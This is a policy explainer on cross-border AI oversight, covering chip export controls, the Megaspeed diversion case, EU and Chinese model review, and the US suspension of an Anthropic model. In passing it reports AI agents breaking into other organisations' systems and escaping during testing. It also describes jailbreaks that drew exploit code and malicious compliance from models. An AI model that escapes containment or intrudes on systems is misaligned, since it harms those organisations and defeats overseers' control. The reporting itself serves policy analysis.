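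As with the American law on Chinese auditors, a refusal has consequences without any proof of wrongdoing. But here a seller that wants to make the sale reads its customer's account of the customer's own checks, and no inspector reads the files. BIS can demand this information later, so a careless seller takes a risk, but nobody independent has to verify the information.

The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, it needs BIS's permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

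BIS also claims that a 2023 rule has always forbidden some of these arrangements. It says that if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, the exporter supplied the chips "for" that company and should have had a licence. BIS tells companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

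#### Five countries, and a warning to others

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS thinks chips are unusually likely to be diverted from there. Shipments to American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the details every month. The remote-computing requirement has no such exemption, so an American company that runs a data centre in Malaysia still needs permission to rent large amounts of the centre's computing power to Chinese companies.

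When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Thai company's access to chips therefore depends partly on Thai officials, much as a Mexican airline's access to new American routes depended on Mexican officials. But the FAA told Mexico which international standards it had failed to meet, whereas Thailand can't tell from a general reference to effective export controls how good its controls have to be.

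BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It would consider restricting imports from such a country, imposing new licence requirements on chips, or moving the country to a less favourable group. It could also temporarily ban exports to the foreign people and companies involved, or put them on the Entity List, its blacklist of parties that need a licence for American goods. The rule's summary does not define tolerating evasion, so a government that lacks the staff to catch smugglers might face the same penalties as one that protects them.

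#### Doubts about the law

BIS may not have the power to do all this. It had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) appeared on 18 November. Unless the bill becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

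The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies do not usually announce that someone else wrote their regulations, so the government seems to have been divided.

### When American inspectors visit

BIS can examine a foreign buyer directly through an end-use check. Its officials visit the buyer before BIS grants a licence, or after delivery to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The visits need the host government's cooperation. In China, the commerce ministry arranges them and sends its own officials along.

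In October 2022 BIS announced that it would put a firm on its Unverified List if the firm's government prevented a check for 60 days. Exporters can't use licence exceptions for sales to a firm on this list, and must get a signed statement from the firm about how it will use the goods. If the government prevented the check for another 60 days, BIS would move the firm to the Entity List.

BIS put 31 Chinese firms on the Unverified List when it announced the policy. China then allowed more checks, and in December 2022 BIS took 25 Chinese firms off the list. That month it also moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. Russia was already under heavy sanctions, so it had little to gain by cooperating. BIS removed another 27 Chinese firms from the Unverified List in August 2023, days before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing. The checks may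 have been sound, but the timing suggests that diplomacy affected when they took place.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows that a successful visit may prove little. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that a Chinese gaming company set up Megaspeed in 2023, and that Megaspeed then spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors. American investigators suspect that some of these chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no public finding has established that it broke American export rules.

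Singapore's home affairs ministry has confirmed that BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 to verify shipments. That December, the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out on-site inspections or reviews in the previous six months and found no illegal transfers. The Business Times asked the Malaysian ministry which sites it had visited and what it had found, but had received no answer when it published *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026).

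In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. An unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times that they found no AI chips, only server racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official alleged that much of the hardware had gone on to China, perhaps by private jet. The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request* notes that nobody has independently confirmed this, but cites shipping records reviewed by Reuters that show the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026.

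On 13 November 2026 Malaysia said it was investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, had illegally sent chips abroad. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that the government also said it had never cleared Speedmatrix of wrongdoing. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that any of the chips had left the country. Since July 2025 Malaysia had required companies to have a permit to export advanced American AI chips, but not to import them.

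These accounts don't necessarily conflict. An inspector who sees 4,000 chips at one site learns only that they were there that day. If the company has bought 10,000, the other 6,000 could be at another site or in China. Unless inspectors record serial numbers, a dishonest company could show the same chips at two sites in different weeks. A Chinese company may also be using a chip remotely while it stays in the rack, which an inspector would see only in customer and network records.

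A better check would start from the seller's list of serial numbers and account for every chip at all the sites at once. Megaspeed says it has hired a US law firm to count all its AI chips and assess its compliance independently. But it has not disclosed how many chips it owns or what BIS examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The law firm's count could be informative if BIS can compare it with Nvidia's sales records. A public statement that everything was in order would be much weaker evidence, since Megaspeed is paying for the work.

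The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a computer at a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the message and reply together take no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A computer in Singapore could therefore distinguish a chip in southern Malaysia from one in Guangzhou, some 2,600 km away. The method would not show who was using the chip remotely.

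### How much of this is auditing?

Judged by whether an outsider compares the facts with a stated standard, only the laboratory test and the end-use check clearly qualify as audits.

| Measure | Who examines what | Is it an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test of chips for China | An independent US laboratory measures a sample from each shipment | Yes, a product test |
| Conditions on the Chinese buyer | The exporter certifies the use and passes on the buyer's description of its checks | No, a self-declaration that BIS may verify |
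| Approved list for the UAE | BIS judges a company's compliance record and American interests | Only partly, since BIS has published no standard |
| Customer checks at data centres | The exporter reads the data centre's account of its own checks | No, a self-declaration with a penalty for silence |
| Licences for the five countries | BIS considers the country's export controls and cooperation | Only partly, as one factor in each decision |
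| End-use checks | BIS officials visit the buyer | Yes, a narrow firm audit |

None of these measures requires BIS to accept a foreign government's finding. BIS may consider how well Malaysia cooperates, and a Malaysian investigation may influence it, but a Malaysian certificate would not entitle Speedmatrix to chips. Megaspeed's case supports caution about foreign findings, because the company cited an inspection by a ministry that later said it had not cleared anyone. BIS could sensibly rely on a foreign inspection only if it knew which sites and serial numbers the inspectors had checked.

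The measures don't test AI safety either. The November rule mentions dangerous uses of AI, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage, but it addresses them through checks on where the user comes from. An approved company in Abu Dhabi could use its chips to train a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, and none of the measures is designed to detect that. The security requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule came a little closer, since they could have made it harder to steal a dangerous model, but they would not have shown whether the model was dangerous.

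## Can a test result keep an AI model out of a market?

The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model after testing it, and China can refuse to let an AI service launch. But the US government was the first known to have forced a leading model off the market because of what testers found. It did so in June 2026, and the model was American. No government seems to admit a model solely because it did well in another country's test.

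### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk in certain uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself. A Canadian company that sells French employers software for ranking job applicants will write its own technical file and sign its own declaration, and no outsider will have to examine the software before it is sold.

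An independent assessor, called a notified body, must check some biometric systems and many products that already need outside approval, such as medical scanners. Article 39 of the AI Act allows an assessor outside the EU to do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the EU's requirements or equivalent ones. The EU has such agreements with the US, Japan and others for goods such as telecoms equipment, but none appears to cover the Act yet.

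Neither side has much reason to hurry, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. A system already on sale when the rules take effect is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, so a foreign company can avoid the assessment for years by launching early.

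### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission enforces through its AI Office. All providers must document their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for large-scale harms, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. As Christoph explains, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Models are therefore selected for the closest scrutiny based on training compute, before anyone has tested them.

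A provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission can request documents under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts for this and demand access to the model, including the source code. Under Article 93 it can then tell the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may discuss remedies with the provider first, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding instead of imposing a measure.

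Article 93 allows the Commission to demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model where necessary and appropriate, without explicitly requiring an evaluation first. Under this wording, the Commission could withdraw a model it had never tested, though the decision would be harder to defend in court.

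Under Article 101 the largest possible fine is:

maximum fine = the greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring its questions or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so refusing the test can cost as much as failing to comply. The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission decides and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

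### What the Commission has done with them

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first requests for information later that month. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August.) One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

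Commission officials have been blunter in public. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, the spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies did report incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said formal investigations could follow.

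The agents escaped while the companies were still testing them, so the incidents also exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might have to wait for a dangerous model to be released before it could act.

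The European Commission may not be ready to run its own evaluations. In September it was still building secure facilities for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 27 November the AI Office announced a workshop for January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, who should qualify for this access and what they should be allowed to see are still open questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging EU leaders to move from making requests to carrying out evaluations and, if necessary, removing models from the market. The signatories complain that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

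### China's review before release

In China, a developer needs official clearance before releasing a chatbot to the public. The Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly every general chatbot.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out a detailed test in February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, ranging from content that undermines the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider, or an assessor that it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and judges the model's answers. The pass mark is:

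acceptable answers ÷ questions asked ≥ 90%

The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The provider submits the results to the internet regulator's provincial office. Regulators can also test the model with their own questions, so a developer can meet every published threshold and still not get clearance.

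Most of this concerns what a model writes. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks China could easily adapt the system to safety risks. That is probably true of the procedure, but the examiners would need a different kind of test, because 1,000 questions and answers show little about whether an agent would break into a server.

The 2024 document also required anyone building a public service on another company's model to choose one that had been filed with the regulator, so a Shanghai company could not put a Chinese interface on an unfiled American model. The Interim Measures also let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

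MacCarthy writes that China had approved no American models by July 2026. This does not show that any had failed the assessment, because leading American developers don't officially offer their models to users in China. The Measures exempt research and internal use, and many Chinese researchers use American models through overseas proxies. The authorities tolerated this until recently, when they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, alleging security flaws that allowed American surveillance.

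### American limits on Chinese models

The US has no general test that a foreign model must pass. The Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from government systems because of where they come from. Several of these bans date from early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government, did not publish its evaluation of DeepSeek until that September, after the bans. Using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. That is a good reason to keep the model out of government offices. However, no rule guarantees that DeepSeek will be readmitted if its next model does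 better.

CAISI's results have no automatic legal effect on American developers either. CAISI tests their models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 these covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

American companies could still use Chinese models in July 2026, and MacCarthy reports that Airbnb used one from Alibaba for customer service. Two House committees were investigating the security risks, and some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban Chinese models from all government devices. The industry analyst Paul Triolo listed several ways a president could go further, including procurement rules and emergency economic powers, none of which would require a model to fail a test.

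### How the US suspended an American model

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary scheme for developers of such models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 days of government access before a release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order states explicitly that it does not authorize a licensing or preclearance requirement.

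Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different law to require Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber-defence.

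Commerce did this with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports that the published rules might otherwise allow. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a rule on goods that could reach foreign military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip exports to particular Chinese customers. This letter, however, covered every foreigner. It also treated online use of a model as an export, despite years of official advice that remote access to software was not one. Lawyers later raised a similar objection to the November rule on remote computing.

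The letter was based on a finding by Amazon researchers, who had used a jailbreak to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said every other model it tried, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could not tell whether Commerce had stronger evidence because it had not published its reasons.

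The order also covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, judged both extremely strong. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

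Anthropic had to do more than pass a retest. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the letter of 30 June cites Anthropic's promises to report security risks and work with the government on future releases, and Commerce reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again. Anthropic had to negotiate these conditions while its product was off the market.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

The government limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to release the model only to a small group of partners at first. OpenAI did so on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company told the government which partners were taking part, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6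 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration was to approve customers case by case, using unclear criteria.

The restrictions ended by 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied having approved the wider release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be legally correct, but Commerce had forced a rival's models off the market two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the request, so the company had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

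No public finding about GPT-5.6 triggered the request. A former White House AI adviser argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a powerful model released. He also says developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

### Comparing the regimes

The table compares how these regimes treat a developer, whether or not it is foreign.

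| Regime | Who tests? | Is the standard public? | Can the developer appeal? | Does a foreign test count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Yes, but technical standards are incomplete | Yes, against a notified body's decision and in court | Only under an agreement, and none appears to exist |
| EU, general-purpose models | The provider and outside experts; the Commission if it chooses | The duties are, but there is no pass mark | Yes, after a hearing, in the EU's courts | Possibly as evidence |
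| China, public services | The provider or its assessor, then regulators | The minimum test is; regulators' own questions are not | Perhaps, under general administrative law | Apparently not |
| US, Chinese models in government | CAISI tests some, but bans don't depend on it | No | No dedicated procedure | No |
| US, advanced American models | Developers, CAISI and others | No; the cyber benchmark is classified | Only on narrow grounds | It has no formal role |

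Grounds for appeal in the United States are narrow because the 2018 export-control law exempts such decisions from most of the court review that federal agencies usually face. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued anyway, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A European developer would have a much better chance of getting a judge to look at the evidence.

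Fable's suspension also shows that a foreign test can have little influence. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before release, and Anthropic says that none of its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Commerce acted on a narrower jailbreak. The two results don't contradict each other, but there was no rule for how much weight the British work should have.

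Christoph suggests a modest way to make foreign tests more useful. Every report would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, and which statistical tests they used. A regulator in Tokyo could then apply its own threshold to someone else's results. It would not have to repeat the test or accept another government's idea of what is safe.

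### Models that anyone can download

Commerce could force Fable off the market within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. It could not have done this if Anthropic had published the model's weights. A file of weights is surprisingly easy to move:

size in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Anyone with a connection of one gigabit per second can download it in about 19 minutes. Storing it at 4 bits per parameter reduces its quality somewhat but shrinks it to 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

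Suppose the Commission ordered a Chinese developer to withdraw such a model. An open licence would be no defence, because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models apply to open ones too. The developer could delete its own page, and European hosting companies would probably remove their copies. Businesses that feared a fine would stop using the model, but they would worry the Commission less than a criminal gang in Prague that already had the file and would keep it. The gang could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass it on under another name, so the original test result would no longer apply to the model in circulation.

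A ban can still be useful. The largest open models need several expensive chips to run, so many companies rent access from a hosting service instead. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. He proposes that cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face host a foreign open model only after it has passed an American safety certification. This would cover much ordinary commercial use and stop some casual misuse.

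Open weights do make testing easier. CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek or the Chinese government to examine DeepSeek's models, whereas a foreign regulator needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model thoroughly. MacCarthy says China is now moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. Chinese authorities could then cut off a dangerous model much as Commerce cut off Fable, but foreign testers would have to ask for access to it.

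## How would a certification scheme for countries' AI oversight work?

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would check whether each country's AI oversight met a common standard. Members would restrict trade with countries that failed. The scheme focuses on how governments supervise developers before models are released, partly because people outside a government's jurisdiction may already have copies of an open model by the time it is banned.

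Nobody has founded an organization to certify countries' AI oversight. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). But that organization's purposes, such as promoting safe and fair AI, are much more general than certification.

### What a country would have to do

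The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators. Trager and colleagues give the example of a standard that would oblige each country to require three kinds of licence.

| Licence for | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Training takes more than 10²⁴ computing operations | Tell the regulator in advance about the data, training and hardware; have the risks evaluated; protect the finished model |
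| A developer | Training above a level of compute still to be set | Prove that its systems are secure, follow rules on sharing models, and document past compliance |
| A data centre | More than 1,000 data-centre-grade chips | Account for every chip bought, guard against theft, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse unlicensed ones |

The thresholds leave a gap. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in training. A thousand of them would reach the model threshold in:

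10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

A data centre with 900 chips would need no licence, yet a customer could use it to train a model above the threshold in less than five weeks. A customer without its own licence would be breaking the law, but the data centre would have no duty to stop it. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators might do better to measure a data centre's total computing speed than to count its chips.

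The model threshold would also need regular revision. If a laboratory learned to train ten times as efficiently, a model that used to take 10²⁴ operations would take 10²³ and no longer need a licence. The IAIO would have to know about the discovery to lower the threshold, and the laboratory's government might not want to tell an organisation with foreigners on its staff. Trager and colleagues would let a government recommend a new threshold without explaining it, much as governments give intelligence to the UN's nuclear inspectors without revealing their sources. They concede that other governments may be slower to act on unexplained advice.

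The US, the EU and China would probably all fail this example standard today, because none of them appears to license the training of frontier models. The final standard could be less strict, because Trager and colleagues want to leave governments some choice about how they meet it.

### The audit

IAIO auditors would check whether a country had written the standard into its law and could reliably enforce it. They would probably also assess how well the rules worked in practice, as FATF does. If members agreed to keep a register of AI chips, auditors could use it to check what regulators told them. For example, if the register showed 20,000 advanced chips in a country whose regulator reported no large training runs, auditors would ask the regulator to explain.

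A small country could ask the IAIO to inspect its developers, while keeping the power to punish them. This would suit Tessel's home country, whose regulator has only eleven employees. It would be cheaper than building an inspectorate, and Trager and colleagues think countries that delegate inspections might also be cheaper to certify. But the IAIO would then be certifying oversight that it partly ran, so someone else should check its inspections.

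### The two trade bans

Under the import ban, members would allow the sale of relevant AI products only if every country in the products' AI supply chain was certified. Under the optional export ban, they would also withhold chips, models and other AI inputs from uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues would borrow a rule from existing export-control groups, whose members try not to undercut one another by selling what another member has refused to sell. They think trade law permits both bans, though a country that lost access to members' markets would surely dispute that.

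*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, a slide presentation by co-author Harack (2024), distinguishes basic from strong enforcement. In the basic version, each member decides whether to impose the bans. In the strong version, a country must put them into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

Suppose France wants to keep buying cheap AI services from an uncertified country. Under basic enforcement it can, and every other member has the same temptation. Under strong enforcement France would lose its own certificate for doing so, and the other members would have to stop buying French AI. To spare its supplier, France would have to persuade the others to change the rules. The governments that want to excuse a rule-breaker would therefore have to organise, a burden that normally falls on those that want to punish it.

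The strong version is also easier to break. If the US left, the remaining members would have to ban American AI or abandon the rule, and many would abandon it. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few large markets could reduce the scheme to its basic version or end it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, treats the import ban as one of the standards for certification and the export ban only as a possible one.

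### Who would gain?

Countries with leading developers are supposed to gain safer AI abroad and secure access to foreign markets, while their own regulators protect trade secrets from outsiders. Other countries would get protection from AI developed elsewhere, better access to the technology, and inspections they couldn't afford alone. Companies would face one set of minimum rules instead of dozens.

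The US looks least certain to gain from the scheme. Its companies already sell AI across most of the world, so the scheme would mainly protect them from a ban that the scheme itself had created. To join, the US would have to value other countries' safety rules enough to let outsiders judge its own. A country that neither sells AI nor wants many chips would lose little by staying out.

### What a customs officer could find out

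A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car where the AI model inside it was trained. She would have to rely on documents, and which ones she needed would depend on how broadly governments wrote the ban. Trager and colleagues mostly refer to products that contain AI, but in one place they propose that "any AI involved in product development" must come from a certified country. That wording could ban a chair if its designer had asked a chatbot from an uncertified country for ideas.

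One proposed method comes from forestry. Timber from a well-managed forest looks like any other timber, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies every trader who handles it, from the forest to the shop. For AI, each supplier could declare which models a component contains and where their developers trained them.

The declarations would have to be very reliable. If a car had 30 components with AI in them, and each declaration had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be:

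1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

A digital fingerprint could prove that a file was identical to a certified model. But a manufacturer that adapts the model to its own cars changes the file, so the fingerprint no longer matches. A company could also disguise an open model from an uncertified country by retraining it. Online services don't pass through customs, so governments would have to work through app stores, payment companies and cloud providers.

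A narrower ban would be easier to enforce. Governments could apply it only to AI models and services themselves, and to products such as medical devices for which manufacturers already have to give regulators a technical file. They could exempt other products, such as furniture.

### Careful firms, careless firms and founders

A careful developer in an uncertified country could not apply for a certificate itself. Its government could invite an IAIO inspection, but a government that has neglected AI oversight may not bother. Trager and colleagues mention that members could instead tie trade to inspections of individual firms, which would help the careful developer, as the EU's exemption helps Angola's national airline. But they worry that this would make certification less attractive to countries. The developer would also have less reason to press its government for reform.

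A careless developer in a certified country could sell to every member until that country's regulator stopped it. The IAIO could not fine the developer, and it would probably hesitate to withdraw the country's certificate because that would punish every other developer there as well. Members would therefore need to keep the power to ban a dangerous model themselves.

Trager and colleagues expect the first members to set up the IAIO and agree on its standards through it, so these countries would be audited against standards they had written themselves. That leaves open who would audit them. The paper also suggests giving the most advanced AI countries more influence on the board, as the UN's nuclear agency reserves seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. This might persuade the US and China to join, but it would make it hard for the IAIO to fail either of them in an audit. The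 founders could reassure other countries by publishing audits of one another before any trade ban took effect.

In 2023 Trager and colleagues hoped a global summit would start the process and governments would settle the organisation's structure within six months of it. They pointed out that 52 governments had negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. At Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration but did not create a certifier.

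### Military AI

The proposal leaves out military AI. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies are building the most advanced systems, that governments already know how to regulate civilian industries, and that arms control would take much longer. They also expect civilian rules to influence military systems, which often use civilian technology.

The boundary between civilian and military AI is unclear. The proposal defines civilian AI as everything except systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, but elsewhere it bases the distinction on how people use the technology. A commercial model that an army later buys is civilian under the first definition but military under the second.

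The first is easier to audit, because a regulator can find out who ordered a model more easily than it can track every use. But it would give governments a reason to move their riskiest projects into state laboratories. A model stolen from one of those would be as dangerous as one stolen from a company, and the IAIO would never have checked the laboratory's security. Members would also struggle to tell whether chips they had sold to a certified country for civilian use were still in civilian hands.

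### Offering rewards instead

Other designs rely more on rewards for joining. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the US and its democratic allies use their lead in AI to offer chips and a share of AI's benefits to countries that accept safeguards. The proposal draws on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed a similar use of the American lead in nuclear technology.

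The nuclear precedent is mixed. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor, and the US supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. An offer of chips would therefore need to come with inspections, and somebody would still have to do most of the IAIO's work.

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that AI's present course could exclude billions of people, especially in Global Majority countries (roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America), and look for ways to widen access safely. This concern is a serious problem for Trager's export ban, because many of the countries that most need help with AI also have the weakest regulators, and a strict certifier would cut them off first. Trager and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking the IAIO,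 or a separate body, to share safe AI technology.

The scheme would depend heavily on what richer countries share. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* compares sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. Sharing resources could spread technology with military uses and slow progress at the frontier. Sharing access is easier to arrange but needs protection against misuse. Sharing money gives recipients the most freedom, but it is hard to organise and may leave them with little part in developing AI.

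Access to finished systems has another advantage for a scheme that punishes failed audits, because a provider can easily withdraw it. But recipients may dislike it for that reason. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues for arrangements that don't depend too heavily on American or Chinese control. If the US government alone could switch off a country's AI, it might do so over a tariff dispute.

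*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Customs officers could enforce this much more easily than a ban on AI imports, because they can count chips. But the threat of losing chip imports would have little force against the US, whose companies design most of the chips. A ban on AI imports could at least deprive American developers of foreign customers.

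### Starting smaller

Christoph's plan for common test reports wouldn't require judging any country's oversight, so a careful developer from a badly governed country would have a fair chance. Governments could also start immediately, because they wouldn't have to agree on a standard for oversight. But the plan wouldn't pressure governments to supervise developers who never ask to sell abroad.

Alternatively, a few like-minded countries could set up a certification club and expand it. Trager and colleagues think such a group could move faster and share secrets more readily, though countries outside it would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate. They suggest starting a club alongside global talks, partly as a fallback if those talks fail.

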